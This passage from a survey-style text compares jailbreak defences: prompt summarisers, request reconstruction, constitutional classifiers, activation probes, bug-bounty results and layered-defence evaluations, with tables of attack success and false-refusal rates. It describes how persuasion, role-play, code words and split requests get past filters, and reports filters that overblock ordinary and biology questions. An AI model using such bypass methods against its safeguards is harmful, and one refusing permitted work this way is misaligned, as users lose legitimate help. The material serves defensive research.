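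3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the 100 pairs, with an instruction to remove persuasive context and keep the original intent.
4. In use, the summariser reads the user's message, and the main model receives only the summary.

For comparison, GPT-4 also summarised prompts without any special training. Of two older defences, one reworded the prompt and the other split its words into unusual fragments. The attack could go through the 40 persuasion techniques ten times, using up to 400 prompts per goal.

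| Defence | Persuasion on GPT-4 | On GPT-3.5 | On Llama 2 | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rewording | 60% | 58% | 34% | 7.99 |
| Unusual fragments | 76% | 62% | 24% | 8.75 |
| Untrained summariser | 46% | 42% | 22% | 6.51 |
| Trained summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Rewording a prompt is a much weaker defence than summarising it because rewording keeps the argument. If the prompt is a letter about a grandmother, rewording leaves the story in place. The trained summariser reduces the letter to a bare request, which the model then refuses because of its safety training.

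Summarising requests makes the model's answers considerably worse. Zeng and colleagues' table shows GPT-4's MT-bench score falling from 8.97 to 6.65, although their text attributes this result to GPT-3.5. Both Claude models also lost more than two points, with Claude 1 dropping to 6.04 (from 8.31) and Claude 2 to 6.03 (from 8.10). The untrained summariser reduced the score slightly more, so most of the loss probably comes from summarising itself. A customer who asks the shop for a polite complaint letter of under 100 words, mentioning a broken lid and a late delivery, may get a generic letter because the summary left out everything except the request for a complaint. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the anti-persuasion instruction is the better choice for GPT-3.5, even though it stops fewer attacks.

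### Why the main model still has to refuse

The summariser doesn't block anything. If s is the share of attacks that it reduces to a bare request, the attack success rate is

s × u + (1 − s) × w,

where u is the success rate of bare requests and w is the success rate of attacks that keep some of their framing. With s = 95%, u = 1% and w = 40%, the result is about 3%. If the model answers 20% of bare requests, the result is 21%, however good the summaries are.

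In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 answered none of the 100 plain harmful requests, so a summariser that always recovered the plain request would have protected it completely. But Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests and only 24.8% of the disguised ones, averaged over 16 attacks, because it often failed to understand the disguises. The same summariser would therefore have more than doubled the attackers' success rate on that model.

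### A defence that transfers to fiction

The summariser also stopped all the handwritten virtualisation templates, and their variants, that Zeng and colleagues tried on Claude 1 and Claude 2, although the harmful half of its training data consisted only of persuasive prompts. Without the summariser, these templates and variants had succeeded more than 1,300 times.

The defence transferred, but this is not evidence that resistance to persuasion made Claude resistant to fiction. Claude's weights were the same in both tests, and Claude 2 had already resisted every persuasive prompt while complying with the templates. The summariser removed the fiction before the request reached Claude, so Claude didn't have to resist it. Without the summariser, the templates would work again.

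The skill of removing a disguise may well transfer more easily than the skill of resisting one. To resist an emotional appeal, a model has to weigh it against its training to refuse, whereas a summariser only has to find the question, which both pleas and stories usually contain. The summariser should have more trouble when no single message contains the question, as when a customer asks for the recipe one ingredient at a time. Zeng and colleagues tested only single messages.

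It is also unclear how much the 50 persuasive examples contributed. Zeng and colleagues did not test the untrained summariser on the templates, and it might have stopped most of them too. Without any attack examples, it had reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 54% to 20%, and the success rate of optimised strings on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 8%. The 50 examples may also not have been purely persuasive, since human labellers found invented scenes in about 8% of similar prompts, which would mean around four of the 50.

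Zeng and colleagues call their defences adaptive because they fitted them to the attack. The 50 persuasive examples came from the same pool of 230 prompts that had trained the attacking model, so they were unusually similar to the attacks the summariser would face. They report no test in which the attacker knew about the summariser and wrote prompts to get past it. The 2% therefore applies to one familiar kind of attack, and the perfect score on Claude comes from templates that nobody had revised in response to the defence.

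### Keeping the original message as well

Newer methods also recover the underlying request but avoid making the model answer from a summary alone. *CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer two versions of each message, one with only the extracted core question and one with the full original message between two copies of that question. If the model refuses either version, or a safety check finds either answer harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the answer to the longer version.

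This seems to solve the summariser's main problem. The average score for ordinary answers, out of 5, went from 4.34 to 4.35 on Vicuna, a small 2023 model, and from 4.43 to 4.40 on Llama 2. But the system has to extract the question, produce two answers and check them.

The strongest result is against DeepInception, the template of nested stories, whose success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 2%. Rewording the prompt, adding a safety reminder and adding examples of refusals all left the rate at 100%. However, simply asking a model several times whether the prompt is harmful reduced it to 8%, so the more elaborate procedure adds little here. Hu and colleagues used a keyword judge, so the 100% may include some harmless stories.

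Extracting the question from a prompt doesn't always remove the fiction. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the original prompt was set in a video game, and the extracted question still mentioned the game. The model answered both versions, and only the check on its answers stopped the attack. Extraction alone would have failed, because it depends on the model refusing the extracted question.

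Hu and colleagues tested CCFC with attack prompts that other researchers had already generated. They report no test in which an attacker knew about CCFC or revised prompts to get past it.

### Looking for what a reconstruction leaves out

DoubtProbe uses a rewritten request only as evidence. The main model works on the original message while the defence examines it, and the system holds back the answer until the defence reaches a verdict. The defence first turns the message into a structured outline, then rebuilds the request from the outline without access to the original, and finally compares the rebuilt request with the original. If something important is missing, the system blocks the request. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original message and can also block the request on its own.

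Suppose a customer hides the request for the recipe in a puzzle with several pieces. The outline might record only that the customer wants help with a puzzle, and the rebuilt request would then be vague and harmless. The mismatch between the rebuilt request and the original suggests that the outline left something out.

Yin and colleagues support this with a short proof. If two different requests produce the same outline, no procedure that uses only the outline can reliably recover the details that distinguished them. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that jailbreaks lose more detail than harmless requests do. The evidence for that comes from the tests, in which DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of everyday instructions and 1.6% of suspicious-looking harmless prompts.

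The results depend heavily on the type of attack:

| Attack | No defence | Reconstruction only | Intent check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code or cipher | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR, prompts written beforehand | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Reconstruction works very well on code but hardly at all on role-play. A DAN prompt states both the persona and the request openly, so the outline can include both and the comparison detects nothing. Persuasion should cause the same difficulty, since an argument for revealing the recipe has to mention it, but Yin and colleagues did not test a separate set of persuasive prompts.

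The 24.9% success rate for role-play is also puzzling. Reconstruction alone lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points and the intent check alone by 10.2. If the system blocks whatever either part blocks, both together should lower it by at most 10.7 points, to 32.1%. The rest must come from differences between test runs, so DoubtProbe may be less effective against role-play than it appears. However, the combined result was similar, at 24.4%, with Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen.

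Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe against attackers who could revise their prompts after seeing how the complete system responded. Out of 100 harmful goals, a program that mutates templates succeeded on 4, PAIR on 10, and AutoDAN-GA, which evolves prompts over many generations, on 22. These programs learned from results but had no access to the outline, the rebuilt request or the separate verdicts, and they were not designed to attack DoubtProbe. An attacker who understood the method could concentrate on fluent role-play and persuasion, where reconstruction has the least to detect.

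### Other ways to recover the request

Back-translation uses a model to infer what request would have produced a draft answer. In Hong and colleagues' tests on the six hosted models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.6%. But the inferred request can lose details the user cared about. Accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell by 60 points, while refusals of harmless open-ended requests rose by only 2.6 points.

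PrimeGuard estimates the intent and risk of a request and uses the result to decide how the model should handle it. On the five small open models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9%, and reduced the success of GPTFuzzer's altered templates by 80.8 points. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on multiple-choice questions and 9.9 points on exact instructions. This is a much better trade-off than that of back-translation, which lowered accuracy by 58.7 and 39.2 points on the same models.

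In these tests, attacks that search for a working prompt received the defended system's replies, so they could adapt to its refusals. The researchers did not design any of these attacks to defeat a particular defence.

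## Checking the answer, alone or together with the request

Screening and rewriting depend on the customer's message, which the customer can phrase in any way. But the recipe has to appear in the answer whether the customer pleads for a sick child, asks for Old Marta or describes a town with painted walls. A filter that recognises the recipe could stop all three attacks without having to recognise persuasion, role-play or invented scenes.

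The filter might be a list of forbidden words, a guard model, or a second call to the main model asking it to review its own answer. The most important choice is whether to give the filter the request as well as the answer.

### What the filter reads

A filter that reads only the answer never receives the customer's argument, so the sick child and the painted wall have no direct effect on it. But the customer can ask the assistant to write "moonlight" for vinegar and "dragon's teeth" for chillies. The answer then looks like part of a fairy tale, so the filter lets it through, and the customer translates it back.

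An exchange classifier reads the request along with the answer, so it can use the request to interpret code words. But it also reads the rest of what the customer wrote, and because it is usually a language model itself, a framing that misleads the assistant may mislead the classifier too. Hong and colleagues' grading test suggests that this could matter a great deal, because their judge's verdicts depended heavily on which version of the request it read, and an exchange classifier reads only the attacker's version.

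Both kinds of filter also have to distinguish usable instructions from discussion of a subject. If Marta reminisces about her sauce for pages without giving any quantities, blocking her is a false refusal.

### Written rules and invented examples

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation, which put one filter on the request and another on the answer. They built the filters as follows:

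1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted subjects in ordinary language. One version restricts the purchase of controlled chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry.
2. A helpful-only model wrote questions on all these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
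4. The researchers fine-tuned language models on this material, along with a large stock of ordinary harmless text.

The sauce shop's constitution might restrict quantities and permit questions about allergens. Without the rule about what is permitted, a filter could learn to treat any mention of the sauce as suspicious. If the shop later wants to protect its pickles too, it can add a rule and generate new examples without first collecting real attacks.

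The researchers also trained the request filter to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the answer filter would have trouble reading answers written in that code.

Chat assistants usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so the answer filter can't wait for the end. After every fragment, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Text that has reached the screen can't be taken back, so the later part of the training uses the highest estimate so far:

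score after fragment t = the maximum of σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ),

where z is the filter's raw output after each fragment and σ turns it into a probability. If the limit is 0.5 and the estimates run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, the answer stops at the third fragment. The later drop to 0.3 makes no difference.

A filter could do well in a test on complete answers and still stop harmful ones too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on about 10,000 answers to attack prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the user would already have seen harmful information.

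### Ten questions and a bounty

Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. The participants knew how the system worked and received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

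Sharma and colleagues justify this target with a simple model of a project that succeeds only if every step does. If full instructions give each of 50 steps a 95% chance of success, the project succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. Suppose the filters leave an attacker with full help on 60% of the steps and, on the rest, partial help that works half the time. The chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%, and the project's chance to about two in a million. They offer this only as an illustration, since real people can notice a mistake and try again.

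Each question had a list of key details that a helpful-only model tended to give, and an automated grader counted how many of them appeared in an attacker's answer. Attackers earned money for an answer that scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports met the half-detail standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. No report matched the full detail of a helpful-only model on more than five questions, and the best participant matched it on six across all their reports.

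The participants tried role-play, well-known persona templates, codes and gradual conversations. But the best reports mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some softened the question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points through volume. This is encouraging evidence about role-play, but Sharma and colleagues don't report success rates for each family of attacks, and their list of common techniques doesn't include persuasion.

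One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error. The system had kept sending up to 128 fragments after the answer filter raised an alarm.

The test also had a serious limitation, because the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses this many requests can protect harmful information quite well, but its operator would soon switch it off.

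### What each filter added

Sharma and colleagues then took a random 10% of the participants' prompts and ran them with different layers switched on.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Safety training made little difference on these prompts. The answer filter removed three quarters of the successes that remained after the request filter, but the researchers don't report a result for the answer filter alone, so the table can't show which filter is stronger.

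They had also tried training the main model on successful attacks, but the resistance it gained did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate filters.

### A version that people could use

A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller models, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In an automated test that included attack techniques absent from the training data, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. False refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

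The first generation's main results therefore come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic. The more practical version, which had a low refusal rate, faced only automated tests in the study, so we don't know how well it would have resisted the same people.

### Reading both sides

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the pair of filters. Attackers could get past the request filter by breaking a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, and past the answer filter by having the model answer in terms that meant nothing without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a new system, developed in three steps.

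Such disguises make a model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks of this kind, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between these two figures worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

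Cunningham and colleagues first replaced both filters with one exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes, each time together with the request. If the customer has asked for "moonlight" in place of vinegar, the classifier can tell what "moonlight" means in the answer. They did not have to train it specially for this, because the existing request filter also worked well on whole exchanges.

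The exchange classifier was tested in another bounty, with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The older pair of filters had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. Four attacks on the older system drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

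This doesn't settle whether reading the request exposes a filter to the attacker's framing. The older system's first filter also read the request, so the test did not compare a system exposed to the framing with one that wasn't. It showed that one filter that reads the whole exchange can do better than two that each read half. The new design also removed the only check that the customer's message could not influence directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could keep an answer-only filter alongside the exchange classifier, but they chose the simpler arrangement.

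### A cheap filter before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair. The second step was to put a smaller classifier in front, which needs about a third as much computing as the main one. It checks every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, roughly 10%. The first classifier can be very sensitive because the second makes the decision, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't affect the customer. However, the second classifier never sees an attack that the first one misses.

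If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The two-stage design, together with newer models and more efficient software, cut the computing to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed. The small first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of the remaining computing because it reads everything, so any further large reduction had to come from that stage.

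### Using the model's own activations

The third step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations. The main model already calculates these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per fragment, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

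Training a probe to work during an answer is difficult because each training label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two answers both begin with instructions for washing jars, and only one goes on to reveal a harmful recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm while the assistant is still explaining how to wash the jars.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 fragments, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm, and they weighted the errors at each position t by

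weight = exp(zₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions),

where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the jars a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm during a harmless answer costs it a great deal.

On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier that needs much more compute. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

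In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a limit, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that reads the text, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. This is plausible, but Chua and colleagues found a fading harm signal, which suggests that a persuasive framing might also weaken the signal a probe relies on. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, so the sauce shop could not add one to a model it rents from another company.

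### How large the improvement is

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
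| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as 13 to two would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour slightly less than 5% of the time. These calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every query as independent, when one persistent attacker may send thousands. The tests also differed in that the older filters protected a different model, and the researchers changed the rewards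 and replaced four of the eight questions before the last two tests.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No participant got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Its refusal rate comes from a trial that ran the filters in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline. Compared with the older pair in the table, the rate is only about a third lower, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

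### Attackers with more time and better tools

A bounty's results depend on who takes part and how much it pays. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside it found several, using substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote.

Anthropic also counts one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation Constitutional Classifiers, evidently in a different round of testing from the one that Sharma and colleagues describe. In early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's request filter for GPT-5.

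The search took months to develop and required hundreds of thousands of queries, far more than most attackers could send unnoticed. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. A filter that judges each exchange separately cannot detect that the same customer has made 600,000 attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections against this attack.

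### Wider coverage in 2026

These filters first covered a narrow set of severe harms, chiefly weapons capable of mass casualties. In June 2026, Anthropic extended the design, a probe followed by a classifier, to cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5. When the filters flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it, which is less annoying for a legitimate user than a refusal. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model.

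Outside testers again found the filters hard to break. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

Days after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor jailbreak, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had deliberately set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the bypass only got through requests within that margin. A retrained classifier now blocks the technique more than 99% of the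 time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

A wide margin can block many harmless questions, as it did in biology. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers still couldn't rely on the model.

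### Harms without a filter

In June 2026, someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by coaxing it past its refusals. The company told SecurityWeek that this does not disable the classifiers, which run separately from the model. This separation is the main advantage of using a separate filter against persuasion and role-play.

But it helps only where a filter covers the subject. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and game cheating as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though other classifiers block some of these topics and the company doesn't consider all of them harmful. For a harm that no filter covers, a persuasive argument has to get past only the model's safety training and any later monitoring. The sauce recipe isn't covered either, because no weapons or hacking filter will recognise it. To filter for it, the shop would have to write its own rules, train its own classifier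 and find out how many harmless questions about chillies the classifier blocks.

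## Testing a combined defence on fixed prompts and against attackers who adapt

Suppose the sauce shop has trained its assistant to refuse, screens each message and checks each reply. It still can't use separate tests of the three layers to work out how often the recipe will leak. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives two reasons. The layers run one after another, so a step that changes the message also changes what the later layers read. An attacker also needs a single prompt that gets past every layer, which may be much harder to find than a different prompt for each. Testers therefore have to attack the assembled defence to measure the residual success rate.

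### What a fair test holds constant

Chouldechova and colleagues compare tests of jailbreaks to medical trials. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new drug is better. A comparison of defences is flawed for the same reason if the goals, the judge, the number of attempts or the attacker's knowledge differ between tests.

Comparisons that use the same set of requests can still mislead if some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests that models had answered 31–52% of the time without any jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. When a defence blocks a harmless request, the test counts a false refusal as a stopped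 attack.

The same judge should grade every answer, and testers should check its accuracy separately for each defence.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Developers can't compare either figure with the result of a ten-attempt test.

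Attackers also differ in what they know. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At the sauce shop, a customer at the lowest level copies a letter that worked on an assistant with no filter. A better-informed customer knows that the shop has a filter but not how it works. The most dangerous customer knows the filter's exact rules and can rewrite the letter to satisfy them. Reš and colleagues tested their defence, which inserts punctuation into requests, on 33 open models against 22 types of attack. They acknowledge that these fixed attacks represent only the customer who doesn't know about the filter.

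Alotaibi and Ahmed show how an attacker can use full knowledge of a defence. Their search program discards any prompt that would be blocked by the filters that take little compute. For defences that change the model's answer, it scores each prompt by how likely the defended model is to comply. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, the search therefore adapts to whatever the developer adds.

Some testers measure the attacker's effort in money or time instead of attempts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of developing a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, experts who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two systems released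 six months apart and reports that one took about 40 times as much expert time to break as the other.

A result also applies only to the set-up that was tested. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the safeguards may differ between them. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they have in mind, before collecting evidence.

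### Fifteen defences in combination

Luo and Han, whose comparison of attacks showed how uneven a model's resistance can be, also tested 15 defences. Some screen the request, some change it, and some judge the request and answer together. Two of them can do either kind of screening. There were too many combinations to test them all, so Luo and Han narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models.
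2. They measured how much each defence, and each combination within one stage, harmed ordinary answers, and kept those that did the least harm.
3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak.
4. They joined the best defences from different stages and tested those combinations too.

Each attack had the same number of attempts per goal with a defence as without one. Luo and Han summarise the protection as

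average reduction = mean of [(success before − success after) ÷ success before],

taken over the attacks and models. They measure usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the defended model's answers with a reference model's. A 9.2% loss would lower a win rate of 80% to about 73%.

They recommend three combinations:

- **Strongest protection:** two guard models on the request, a safety reminder, and three guard models on the exchange.
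- **Most useful answers:** the same two request guards, and two guard models on the exchange.
- **Least memory:** two small guard models on the request only.

| Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Size of added models | Added delay | Highest remaining success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest protection | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion weights | 2.16 s | 7% |
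| Most useful answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 20% |
| Least memory | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | none | 57% |

The last column shows that the average is a poor guide to how often a particular attack still succeeds. The smallest combination reduced attack success by 86.7% on average and stopped two attacks completely, but nested rewriting still succeeded on 43% of goals against Vicuna and 57% against GPT-3.5. This combination used less memory than the two larger ones but reduced usefulness more than either.

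Combining layers at different stages did improve the defence. In the second combination, the two request guards achieved an 82.3% reduction alone, the two exchange guards achieved 83.7%, and all four together achieved 94.6%. The request guards were weak against nested rewriting, while the exchange guards were weak against SequentialBreak, which hides the request in a game or a list of questions.

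But three guards on the request alone achieved 94.2%, so adding a second stage may not be much better than adding another good filter at the same stage. The main advantage of using both stages was a smaller loss of usefulness, 7.8% compared with 9.9%. The safety reminder achieved only 18.1% by itself.

Small differences between combinations are unreliable. The two request guards alone stopped every attempt that used one fixed template. With exchange guards added, the same attack succeeded on 3% of goals. Extra filters can only block more, so the difference must come from the test runs or the software.

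### The same combinations on newer models

Luo and Han then tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from 2026, using 200 harmful goals, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier goals. They also counted how often the models refused 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of these questions.

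| Model | Combination | Average reduction | Highest remaining success rate | Change in usefulness | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Strongest protection | 100.0% | 0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Most useful answers | 92.3% | 1.0% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Least memory | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Strongest protection | 96.3% | 16.5% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
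| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Most useful answers | 96.1% | 13.0% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Least memory | 84.8% | 57.0% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reductions were similar, at 92.3% and 90.4%, but the attacker's best result was 1% in one case and 21.5% in the other. The average gives every attack the same weight, however weak it was to begin with. An attack based on optimised strings, which fell from four goals to one (a 75% reduction), therefore counts as much as nested rewriting, which fell from 104 goals to none (100%).

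The two measures of usefulness also rank the combinations differently. The smallest combination refused the fewest tricky questions but had the worst AlpacaEval results. Its guards can only block requests, so they presumably refused a fair number of ordinary instructions. A shop that tested only tricky questions would therefore choose the combination likely to serve its ordinary customers worst.

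The SequentialBreak results are this study's closest evidence about invented scenes. On Gemini, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of goals without added defences and on 13–16.5% with any of the three combinations. It was the only attack to get past the strongest combination. The remaining successes may not all involve virtualisation, since one of the attack's templates has no scene.

### The attacks that were left out

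The five attacks used to choose the combinations did not include persuasion or personas. Luo and Han dropped personas because they did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They replaced persuasion with nested rewriting, which had a higher average success rate.

This seems a missed opportunity, because both families still worked on the two old models used to test the defences. The persona with the highest average success rate had worked on 99% of goals against Vicuna and 64% against GPT-3.5, and persuasion had worked on 70% and 59% respectively. Luo and Han could have measured how well each combination of defences stopped these attacks, but the 97.4% reduction they report covers neither family.

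Luo and Han also selected the attacks by their results on undefended models. This method could miss an attack that had mediocre results there but was especially good at getting past a guard model. They acknowledge the problem, but argue that choosing attacks to suit particular defences would introduce its own bias. One of the five attacks is called Adaptive, although they used a template and string that its inventors had prepared earlier.

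Luo and Han also kept safety training fixed because most people who deploy a model can't retrain it. The study therefore can't show how much each combination depends on the model's own refusals, or whether better training would make some of the filters unnecessary.

### Ten attempts at a layered defence

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) of the University of New Brunswick let the attacker adapt to the defence. They tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a defence that adds two layers and requires no further training.

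The first layer adds safeguards to every request. At the sauce shop, the software would put markers around the customer's message and tell the assistant to treat everything between them as text to examine, not as orders. It would also add a reminder to stay safe after the message, so that the reminder is the last thing the assistant reads before answering.

After the assistant writes its reply, the same model rereads it in a new conversation without the customer's message. If the model judges the reply harmful, the customer gets a refusal instead. Because this check is answer-only, a harmful reply in code might get through.

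Bayoumi and colleagues tested each defended model with one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful goals. They then had another small model, Mistral 7B, attack the same goals in conversations of up to ten attempts. It wasn't told which defence was in place, but after each failure it could use the defended model's reply to revise its prompt. The same automated judge graded both tests. The researchers had to tell the attacking model not to soften its goals, because otherwise its prompts drifted towards requests that the defended model could answer harmlessly.

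The table shows the percentage of harmful goals achieved and the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking questions refused.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Qwen, false refusals | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts | Llama, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
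| Markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

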